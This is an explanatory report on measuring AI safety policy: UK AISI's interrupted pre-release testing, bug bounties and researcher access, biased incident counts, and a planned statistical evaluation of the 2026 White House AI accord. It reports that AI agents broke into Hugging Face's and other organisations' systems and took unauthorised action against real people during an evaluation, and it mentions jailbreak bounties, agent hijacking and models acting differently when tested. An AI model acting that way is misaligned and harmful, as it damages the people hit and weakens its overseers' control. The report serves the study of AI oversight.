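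An evaluator has to establish what happened before using the interruption as evidence, and some of it is uncertain. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group of organisations on 1 September. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing. De Zoete confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that his institute did not have access, and added that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also wrote that his institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September.

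On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share these models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately reply.

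| Model | Released | Did UK AISI test it before release? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | Confirmed by UK AISI's director |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | Confirmed by UK AISI's director and the Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not | Politico's report; a British official confirmed the White House request |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | The same |

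The official confirmed the request, but not that the companies complied or that UK AISI had seen none of the three models earlier. It is also unclear whether the request explains the absence of Mythos 5.1. An unnamed American official told Politico that prior review had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The American review may have finished early enough to allow this, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official suggested.

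The end of the interruption is just as unclear. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. A Reuters story carried by the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), notes that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said UK AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not list all the models, and that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access.

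UK AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October, but it is unconfirmed whether it had begun testing Opus 5.5, Sol or Luna. Narayan spoke of those arrangements partly in the future tense. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he said he was very confident that "we will be able to test the latest generation of models". He also warned that nobody who relies on another country's technology can be sure an outcome is permanent.

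### Could the interruption show what British testing achieves?

Only OpenAI and Anthropic are reported to have received the request, so Google could serve as a comparison. An evaluator could use a difference-in-differences method: count the serious flaws found in Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna in the months after their release, subtract the number for their predecessors, and then subtract the corresponding change between Gemini 4 Argon and its predecessor. At least one of the predecessors had been tested by UK AISI, which ran cyberattack simulations on Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic. If British testing matters, the number of flaws should have risen more, or fallen less, in the models that missed it than in Gemini.

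But American authorities did test these models, since the purpose of the White House request was to let them do so first. The comparison could therefore show at most what a British test adds to an American one, and perhaps not even that. If CAISI examined these models more thoroughly than usual because it had been asked to clear them for foreign partners, a smaller number of flaws in them could be due to better American testing, and British testing would look useless or even harmful.

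The interruption was also short, with only 20 days between the release of the three models and Narayan's announcement. UK AISI could have tested the models soon after access resumed, so they may have been without its scrutiny for only a few weeks, and flaws can take months to come to light. OpenAI also gave Sol and Luna the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, so users were still protected by any improvements that British testers had prompted earlier. To measure the effect of stopping testing, an evaluator would need a gap long enough for a developer to build new safeguards without the testers' help.

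Release terms differed as well. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, with relaxed safeguards. OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra widely available but restricted its most advanced hacking abilities, at first to a small group of testers, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). A model with few users may have few recorded incidents because few people can misuse it, or many because those users are experts who explore its limits, so the number of incidents would be a poor measure of the value of a test in London.

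Even OpenAI's own models from that month differed in hacking ability. The company rated Astra's as "Critical", the highest level in its framework, and Sol's and Luna's one level lower. In a test using recent, realistic flaws in browser software, Astra developed working attacks in up to 31.5% of attempts, Sol in 5.5% and Luna in none. OpenAI therefore had strong reason to protect Astra more heavily, regardless of what the British testers did.

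Published results on resistance to attack illustrate how badly a comparison can go wrong. OpenAI tried a fixed set of jailbreaks on each model, without the additional safeguards that surround it in its products. The table gives the percentage that each model resisted:

| Model | Position in the interruption | Severe biological requests | Cyber requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Released before it | 10.3% | 59.0% |
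| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI tested it before release | 98.2% | 91.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Reportedly withheld from UK AISI | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly withheld from UK AISI | 73.0% | 87.5% |

GPT-6 Sol, which did not undergo British testing, scored 17 percentage points lower than Astra on biological requests and 12 points lower on cyber requests, but 71 and 21 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two comparisons suggest opposite effects of losing the testing, and neither measures the effect of UK AISI. OpenAI credits new training methods for the GPT-6 family's higher scores, and it chose jailbreaks that had been designed to defeat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly.

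A comparison over time would not work because too much else changed in the same weeks. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and tightened its security after its agents compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. UK AISI was rebuilding its test environment after agents in one of its evaluations took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. On 9 October, two days before the reported reversal, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This reporting rule alone could increase the number of recorded incidents, which would be a detection effect.

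Finally, the choice of models was less random than it seems. The White House reportedly asked for first access to whatever the two companies were about to release, apparently because it worried about what the newest models could do. It did not choose among new models of the same kind. The timing may therefore be related to the danger, just as Ohio's letters went to the largest polluters.

The interruption could still help answer the narrower question of whether British testers catch flaws that others miss, if UK AISI has since tested the versions of Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna released on 22 September. Any serious flaw UK AISI found in them would be one that the developer and the American testers had both missed before release. As with CAISI's discovery in ChatGPT Agent, an earlier test might have kept the flaw out of the released model. Three models are too few to estimate how often British testers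 catch what others miss, but one serious flaw would show that they sometimes do.

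## Researcher access and bug bounties: more searching finds more problems

Government testers examine a few models under agreements with developers. Many other outsiders search AI systems for faults, and developers encourage them in several ways. Researcher access programmes give academics free use of a model. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Some developers invite a red team, a group they pick to attack a system. Others pay bug bounties, rewards for valid reports of flaws.

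Researcher access is often less generous than it sounds. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), successful applicants normally receive $1,000 of credit for using Claude, but only for models that anyone can already pay to use. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 on similar terms. The credit helps a student with no budget, but a well-funded laboratory could do the same research without joining. Participants in both programmes must obey the ordinary usage policies, so a researcher who tries to make a model misbehave risks losing their account. Anthropic advises people who want to study jailbreaks to apply to a bounty programme instead.

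Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a bounty that pays for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI runs a similar one for biological misuse (OpenAI, 2026). An earlier version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), put all prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic also has a public bounty for ordinary security flaws in its code and computer systems.

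| | Anthropic's model safety bounty | OpenAI's biology bounty | Anthropic's security bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Anyone who follows the rules and is not under sanctions |
| What they can test | A free copy of the newest model with its current safeguards | OpenAI's leading models, from GPT-5.6 onwards | Anthropic's code and systems, but not the behaviour of its models |
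| What they can publish | That they take part, but no jailbreaks without permission, even after a fix | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement | Flaws, once Anthropic has agreed in writing |
| What the developer promises | Up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | A reply within three business days, and a fix "to the extent feasible" |

The non-disclosure agreements help keep dangerous methods away from attackers. They also prevent outsiders from counting the flaws that invited researchers found, or checking whether the developer fixed them. None of the three programmes sets a deadline for fixing flaws.

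Eligibility rules affect how many flaws a programme records. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for other safety problems, including attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks a user's AI agent. Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify, but one that works one time in five could still do great harm across millions of users. OpenAI could raise its count of valid reports just by lowering the threshold.

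Legal protection for researchers also has gaps. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) offers a safe harbour for security research but excludes adversarial testing of models. HackerOne, which hosts bounty programmes, has a separate safe harbour for AI research that covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, but it applies only if the client opts in. HackerOne also argues that a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, whereas Anthropic reserves that decision for itself. Researchers who fear a lawsuit may search less or not report what they find, so better legal protection could increase the number of reports even if models stayed the same.

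### Why a safer system can have more reported flaws

Suppose that an AI system has 100 flaws and its developer finds 10 of them. The developer then opens the system to outside researchers. A year later the system has 80 flaws, and the developer and the outsiders together find 40 (the figures are invented):

| | Before opening access | After opening access |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the system | 100 | 80 |
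| Share found | 10% | 50% |
| Reported flaws | 10 | 40 |
| Flaws nobody has found | 90 | 40 |

Reported flaws have quadrupled, although the system has a fifth fewer flaws than before. If the developer fixes everything on its list, the number left for an attacker to discover has fallen by more than half. The count misleads because it is the product of two things:

reported flaws = flaws in the system × share found

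Someone who sees only the reports cannot tell whether the number of flaws has changed or the share that the developer finds. The same 40 reports would appear if the system had become much worse, with 400 flaws, and the developer still found only 10% of them.

A comparison group does not solve this. Suppose a competitor that admits no outsiders has 100 flaws and finds 10 in both years. Difference-in-differences on reported flaws gives (40 − 10) − (10 − 10) = +30, so opening access looks harmful. The same calculation on actual flaws gives (80 − 100) − (100 − 100) = −20. The parallel trends assumption holds in this example, but the estimate still has the wrong sign because joining raises the share of flaws that get reported.

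Evaluators can sometimes estimate what share of flaws has been found by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws and the other finds 20, including 10 that the first team also found. The first team has found half of the second team's flaws. If it has also found half of all flaws, there are about 80 in total. But some flaws are easier to find than others, and both teams will tend to find the easy ones. This increases the overlap, which makes the estimate of 80 too low.

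### Incident databases have the same problem

Public databases of AI incidents rely largely on news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely a harm is to be noticed and reported. If use doubles while harm per use halves, the amount of harm stays the same, but the count triples if each harm becomes three times as likely to be reported.

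One of their examples concerns chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. They used an AI model to search the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 were about individual people and three were about safety tests, so almost all of the increase in estimated cases came from the other three, which each covered many people. One of those three drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users, and the increase might have looked far smaller if OpenAI hadn't published it.

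*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that the databases also miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, adds that sudden and alarming events get into the databases more easily than slow harms such as emotional dependence.

Developers' own figures are no better for comparing companies. Anthropic reports how many accounts it has banned, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that only 64% of 264 companies selling AI products had a channel for reporting flaws. The other 36% may receive very few reports, however many flaws their products have.

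### What studies of software bounties have measured

Netscape offered a software bounty as early as 1995, so software bounties have been studied more than AI ones. Most of these studies count reports. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied a change at Google, where several of them worked. In July 2024, Google raised its rewards for the most serious flaws by up to 200% in one programme and left two others unchanged. Over the next six months, the programme with higher rewards received reports of about 13 more flaws a month, an increase of roughly 37%. The evidence that higher rewards caused the overall increase is inconclusive, but it is stronger for the most valuable flaws. Experienced researchers who changed what they looked for found some of these, and a few very productive newcomers found others.

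Google, not individual researchers, chose when to raise its rewards, so the study avoids some of the selection problems that arise when comparing firms with and without bounties. However, it estimates the effect of paying more in an existing programme and cannot show what would have happened without a bounty.

Sridhar and Ng (2021) compared bug bounty programmes using data from HackerOne, where Ng worked. They used instrumental variables to account for hidden differences between programmes, as researchers did for the 33/50 pollution programme. They concluded that bounties are a cost-effective way for companies of all types to improve security. But they measured the number of valid reports, so their study could not show whether attackers succeeded less often, even with a perfect instrument.

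Bounties also compete for researchers. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) studied 35 programmes on HackerOne and found that each new programme reduced submissions to existing ones. If a new bounty gains 20 reports and an existing one loses 10 as a result, a difference-in-differences comparison of the two would put the new bounty's effect at 30 reports.

As with government testing, a report achieves little if the company's own staff would have fixed the flaw in time. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) points out that it also achieves little if no attacker would ever have found the flaw. The paper uses rediscovery as a guide to this, because an attacker might also find a flaw that two people found independently. In the released versions of two web browsers, Firefox and Chromium (the basis of Google Chrome),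 people rediscovered about 9% of flaws. Outside researchers tended to report different types of flaws from those that staff found, which suggests that bounties add something to a company's own work, although the flaws that attackers used differed from both.

*Does the Outsider Help?* uses a more relevant outcome, the number of data breaches, and finds that breaches increased after firms adopted bounties, except at highly risk-averse firms, where they decreased. Bounties may attract malicious hackers as well as helpful ones. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a theoretical paper, describes how bounties could instead reduce attacks, because some hackers who might have attacked a firm report flaws to it. Selection could also explain the increase, since a firm that expects more attacks has more reason to start a bounty. Firms with bounties may also be better at noticing intrusions, which would raise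 the number of breaches recorded. This is too little evidence to conclude that bounties cause or prevent breaches.

### A sudden increase in searching

The most informative evidence on attacks comes from Project Glasswing, an early-access programme rather than a bounty. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 to give selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) followed 13 participants, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and compared them mainly with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms already barred from using its models. These firms had not declined to join, so the comparison avoids that form of selection, but Anthropic had chosen the participants from among the most important software makers in the United States.

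Participants more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the Chinese firms and did not take longer to fix them. The two groups had followed similar trends before the launch, and repeating the analysis with a false start date a year earlier showed no effect. Some partners had used the model for several weeks before the launch, so Mosk measured changes from February 2026 to keep part of the effect out of the baseline.

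Before the programme, attackers exploited 1.4% of participants' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. Extra disclosures alone can explain most of the fall. For example, if attackers exploit 14 flaws, the share is 1.4% when a firm discloses 1,000 flaws and about 0.6% when it discloses 2,500. The study is good evidence that publishing many more flaws did not help attackers, but it does not show that attacks became rarer. Some of the benefit may come later, if participants fixed flaws that attackers would otherwise have discovered. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the fixes.

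Mosk found that outside researchers who had previously worked only on participants' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Some of this spillover may have reached the comparison group, because more independent researchers received credit for finding flaws in Chinese products. If so, the comparison understates how much disclosures rose at participants.

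### Flaw reporting for AI

Much less is known about whether reporting makes AI systems safer. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers did not know where to send a report. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and the forms had from 7 to 53 fields. There was little evidence that developers published the reports they received or shared them with competitors, even though one jailbreak may work on several companies' models.

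Longpre and colleagues built a single form that can send the same report to many developers and databases. They have not yet tested whether it increases reporting or speeds up fixes. If it succeeds, it will also change report counts, because a flaw that affects five developers might previously have produced one report and could now produce five. Anyone comparing counts across years would need to link the duplicates.

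### How much access, and to what

Recording access as a yes or no hides large differences. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into access to the model, information about the model and time. At the lowest of the paper's three levels, testers can send the model questions and read its answers but receive little other information. At the highest, they can inspect the model's internal workings, retrain it and see comprehensive documentation. Testers often get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, and UK AISI each had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5.

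Suppose one developer admits 5 researchers for 3 days and another admits 50 for 20 days. The first gets 15 researcher-days of searching and the second gets 1,000, but a comparison based only on whether developers grant access would treat them as equal. If that comparison found an average effect close to zero, it could mean that access does not work or that most participants offered very little of it.

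Developers also choose what outsiders look for. Anthropic gives participants in its model safety bounty a list of harmful biological questions and pays only for jailbreaks that get the model to answer them. If nobody succeeds for a year, that is encouraging evidence about biological misuse, but we learn little about fraud or emotional manipulation.

The choice of researchers matters as well as their number. Markovich and Kretschmer (2025) used data from Bugcrowd, another bounty company, and found that private programmes, which admit selected researchers, outperformed public ones. Admitting everyone can bring in more people but lower the quality of their reports. However, a developer that selects researchers could also invite people who are unlikely to find anything embarrassing.

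Developers choose how much access to give, which makes it hard to tell whether access improves safety by comparing their models. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the deepest access might suit models whose capabilities have jumped. If developers follow this advice, access will appear to make models more dangerous, just as government testing can appear to. If confident developers give the most access, the comparison will instead overstate how much access improves safety.

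### Choosing a better outcome

The average time to fix a flaw depends on which flaws people find, although it seems a fairer measure than the number of reports, since a developer should not look worse merely because it receives more of them. Suppose a developer has 10 difficult flaws that take 60 days each to fix, then opens a bounty and receives reports of 30 easy ones that take 5 days each. Its average falls from 60 days to under 19, although it is no faster at fixing either kind. Flaws in released products may also take longer to fix than flaws in unfinished ones. Atefi and colleagues found averages of 81 days for released versions of Chromium and 12 for development versions, though in Firefox the development versions took longer.

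The measure also depends on the starting date. Mosk counted from the day a company reserved an official identifier for a flaw, which it usually does after accepting the report. A company that takes a month to accept reports would look faster than it is. Averages that include only completed fixes leave out the flaws that a developer never fixes. An AI developer can also record a quick fix by blocking the exact wording of a jailbreak while a slightly different wording still works.

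Checking whether a flaw returns in the next model would expose some of these superficial fixes. Problems do persist or reappear between versions. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) describes earlier research by Cannavale and colleagues, who tracked the security of code written by 12 models from three families. Some types of weakness persisted from version to version, and others were regressions.

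As a measure, recurrence is limited to flaws that somebody has already found, so a closed developer may have no list to check. A developer can also train its next model on the reported examples without fixing the underlying problem. Evaluators could guard against this by testing new variations of each flaw on every developer's models, but non-disclosure agreements may prevent them from getting the original examples.

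A hidden test set comes closest to a common outcome measure. An independent body would write a fixed set of attacks, keep it secret and run it on every developer's public models, whether or not the developer admitted outside researchers. Joining a programme or having more outsiders search for problems would not directly change the score.

Such a test can still mislead. The attacks pass through the developer's computers, so the developer could find them in its records and train its next model to resist them. It could also recognise the tester's account and apply stricter safeguards to it. The evaluator would reduce both risks by using ordinary-looking accounts and holding back some attacks for later rounds. A model that refused almost everything would score very well, so the test should include harmless requests that a good model should answer. The evaluator also has to use the same kind of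 access for every developer, because some safeguards are in the product built around a model rather than in the model itself.

A fixed set of test attacks also becomes less representative as attackers invent new methods. Attackers exploit different types of flaws from those that outside researchers report, so a set written only by researchers could miss the attacks that matter most. Adding methods from real attacks would help, but it would make new scores harder to compare with old ones unless the evaluator also kept running the original set.

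## The 2026 White House accord: planning an evaluation in advance

In most of the earlier cases, researchers arrived after the programme had begun and had to work with whatever records they could find. For the newest AI pledge, an evaluator could still plan the study in advance. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and its first deadlines fall on 31 December. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain.)

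### Four layers, six signatories

The text is only 308 words long, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. It covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially where cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats are concerned. They should also keep models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
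2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the signatories agreed the accord, but did not sign. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) recounts reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated a draft, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support.

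The accord contained no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| An internal team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
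| A public roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A review of compliance by independent board members (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

Companies "will aim" to hold the board review, according to the wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline in the table before an auditor had examined a single model. The accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

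### The case for the accord and the case against

In a statement, Zuckerberg called it a significant step that "every major American lab" had committed to controls and several layers of audit (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, sees the accord as balancing regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety methods (NEPM, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Even Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has called for slower AI development, signed the accord, though he described it as only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

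Trump called the accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks argues that it has more than moral force, because securities law and other existing laws would penalise a company that ignored problems its auditors had found. Rozen and Alper (2026), in *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards*, also report AI safety advocates' reply that such laws act only after the harm is done. If Sacks is right, audits could lead companies to fix more problems, but fear of liability could also tempt them to hire less thorough auditors.

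Many critics object that the companies will be judging themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, argues that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, likes the idea of independent auditors but wants them to report to an independent federal agency instead of to the companies' chief executives. An article in Just Security raised a related objection to a June 2026 order that invited developers to submit models for government testing, arguing that a voluntary scheme cannot bind unwilling developers.

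Others doubt that anyone could tell whether a company had broken its word. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a writer whose team negotiated binding agreements with companies for CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investment. The writer complains that no one could falsify a statement that the companies "believe" they "should" adopt the four layers. This is a little harsh, because the accord also describes the companies as "committed to doing this". The December deadlines also answer part of the objection, since an outsider could in principle check whether a company has hired an auditor.

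The disagreement is mostly about whether auditors whom the companies choose and pay will change how those companies build AI. Responsible Care gives the critics some support, because outside certification does not seem to have made that programme effective. But chemical plants in the 2000s differ greatly from AI developers, so a study of the accord itself would be better evidence.

### The effect and the measure

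The evaluator must first specify which effect to study. The accord could change the companies that signed it, raise standards at companies that did not, or lead to a law. Comparing signatories with non-signatories can estimate only the effect of signing. More precisely, the study could estimate how signing changed, on average, the behaviour of the six signatories' models on sale in June 2027, compared with how each company's models would have behaved if it had stayed out while the other five signed. The comparison assumes that the other five still signed because Microsoft and Amazon can copy any standards the signatories publish, and would do so even if one signatory had stayed out.

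The next step is to choose a common outcome measure, and much of the accord is too vague to supply one. The AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky pointed out that the text doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls", according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The promise about hacking is more concrete, and an independent body could test it by giving every company's models the same 1,000 simulated office tasks. Each task would involve a computer system that the model has no permission to enter, and the measure would be the percentage of tasks in which the model enters it anyway. The tasks should stay secret and look like ordinary work, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would for a customer.

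Counting real break-ins would be a poor substitute. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into organisations during the summer, and PYMNTS reports that some of those organisations never noticed. Signatories' new internal teams and auditors will presumably notice more break-ins, so signing could raise the count even if the number of break-ins stayed the same.

The evaluator should also choose one main outcome and treat any others as background. Each extra outcome is another chance for a benefit to appear by luck, so the usual correction for testing two outcomes lowers the significance threshold for each from 5% to 2.5%. With only eight companies, as explained below, even a perfect result cannot meet the 2.5% threshold.

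### Measuring both groups before the deadlines

An independent body would then test the models of all eight companies before 31 December and again in June 2027. December is slightly late for a baseline, because the companies have had since September to act on their promises. It would help to test older models that are still available, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Both came out on 22 September, a week before the signing, and Zuckerberg's idea dates only from a state dinner around that time. The developers may since have changed the filters around these models, but they cannot have trained them to satisfy the accord.

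Testing models from two or three earlier dates would also show whether the summer before the accord was unusually bad. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in the preceding months in which their models reached systems outside a test environment. If the companies signed after an unusually bad summer, their models might have improved anyway, as with the hospitals that joined a programme after a bad year.

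The evaluator also needs a record of what each company was already doing. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were among those that had previously committed to independent evaluators. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring its first auditor or by giving a new title to an evaluator it already uses, and only the hiring could be an effect of signing.

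The evaluator would make 32 entries, one for each of the four layers at each of the eight companies. Each entry would record whether the practice existed on 29 September, when it began and what the evidence is. Microsoft and Amazon belong in this record as much as the signatories do. If Microsoft already has an internal team, an outside evaluator and a board committee, its behaviour shows how a company acts with the accord's practices but without signing, rather than how a company acts without any of them.

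### Other things that could move the results

Laws and events that affect all eight companies equally will drop out of a difference-in-differences estimate. The evaluator should list in advance the ones that may not:

- In September California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, as Rozen and Alper report. Rules for auditors matter most to companies that hire them. If the law makes audits more thorough, the signatories may benefit most, and some of its effect will look like an effect of signing.
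- The June order asks developers to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Microsoft had already agreed to testing by CAISI, as The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes, so one of the two non-signatories has outside testers of its own.
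- Microsoft and Amazon have signed the whole EU Code of Practice, while Meta has refused and xAI has signed only one chapter. If the Code works, it will improve the comparison group and make the accord look worse.
- On the day of the signing, a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to Nautilus. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Both companies had reasons to be careful that had nothing to do with the accord.

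Listing these influences does not remove them, but it makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away afterwards. If the evaluator writes in December that California's law will probably make the signatories look better than they are, nobody can reasonably claim in July that the law hid the accord's success.

### Publishing the plan

The last step before testing is to publish a dated analysis plan. It should state the companies in each group, the main outcome, the test dates, the calculation and the smallest improvement that would matter in practice. The list of companies comes first because, in the analysis of the EU Code, moving xAI from one group to the other was enough to reverse the result.

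The plan should also set rules for events that could complicate the evaluation. David Robinson, a former leader on OpenAI's safety team, told KSL that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks", so each company may have several models on sale in June. The evaluator could commit to testing each company's most capable model that any customer can buy. A company might release nothing new, or withdraw the model tested in December. Microsoft might sign in the spring. The simplest rule is to keep every company in its 31 December group, since moving Microsoft would leave Amazon as the only non-signatory.

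The secret tasks cannot go into a public plan, so the evaluator could leave them with a third party, who would later confirm that nobody had changed them after seeing the first results.

### Six companies out of eight

Even a well-planned study has only eight companies. A permutation test can handle so few because it does not need a large sample or a bell-shaped distribution. The evaluator calculates the difference between signatories and non-signatories, then recalculates it for every other way in which six of the eight companies could have been the signatories. If the accord had no effect and every grouping was equally likely, the actual difference should not be unusual compared with the recalculated ones.

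There are (8 × 7) ÷ 2 = 28 ways to choose the two companies that stay out, and so 28 groupings. Suppose that the rate of unauthorised access changes as follows between December and June, in percentage points (the figures are invented):

| | Changes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Six signatories | −9, −8, −7, −6, −5, −4 | −6.5 |
| Two non-signatories | −3, −1 | −2.0 |

The signatories improved by 4.5 points more than the non-signatories. No other grouping gives the signatories as large an advantage, because the two companies that improved least are the two that did not sign. The one-sided p-value, which is the share of groupings at least as favourable to the accord as the real one, is therefore 1/28, or about 3.6%, the lowest possible value. An evaluator who also wants to allow for the possibility that signing does harm would usually double it to 7.1%, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

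A single signatory with a disappointing result would make even the one-sided test inconclusive, although the accord might have worked well at the other five. If the non-signatories' changes had been −5 and −1, and −3 had belonged to a signatory, 3 of the 28 groupings would be at least as favourable and the p-value would be 10.7%. Testing each model on 10,000 tasks instead of 1,000 would measure each company's rate more precisely, but it would not increase the number of groupings.

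The choice of companies also changes the minimum:

| Companies in the comparison | Possible groupings | Lowest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Six signatories, Microsoft and Amazon | 28 | 3.6% |
| The same without Nvidia, which is mainly a chip company | 21 | 4.8% |
| The same eight, if Microsoft counts as a signatory | 8 | 12.5% |
| The same eight plus AMD and Palantir | 210 | 0.5% |

According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, AMD and Palantir executives also attended without signing, so both companies could be added to the non-signatories. Adding them would make a very low p-value possible, but neither company is known for developing frontier models, so their results would be weak evidence of how Google or Anthropic would have behaved without the accord. Zuckerberg's remark about "every major American lab" raises the same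 doubt about Microsoft and Amazon, and if he is right, the study has no suitable non-signatories.

Self-selection is a deeper problem than the number of companies. The risk of a false success is 3.6% only if all 28 groupings were equally likely, as in a lottery. But companies chose whether to sign, and Meta's chief executive drafted the accord, so a grouping with Meta outside was never very likely. Suppose companies signed only if they had already planned to tighten their controls. The signatories would then improve most even if the accord did nothing, and the test would return 3.6% every time instead of once in 28 times.

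### How uneven the odds of signing could be

Sensitivity analysis quantifies this objection. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's version assumes that a hidden trait, such as an existing plan to improve security, makes some companies more likely to sign. It allows the odds of signing to differ between any two companies by up to a factor called Γ (gamma), which would be 1 if a lottery decided who signed. The evaluator raises Γ until the result stops being statistically significant.

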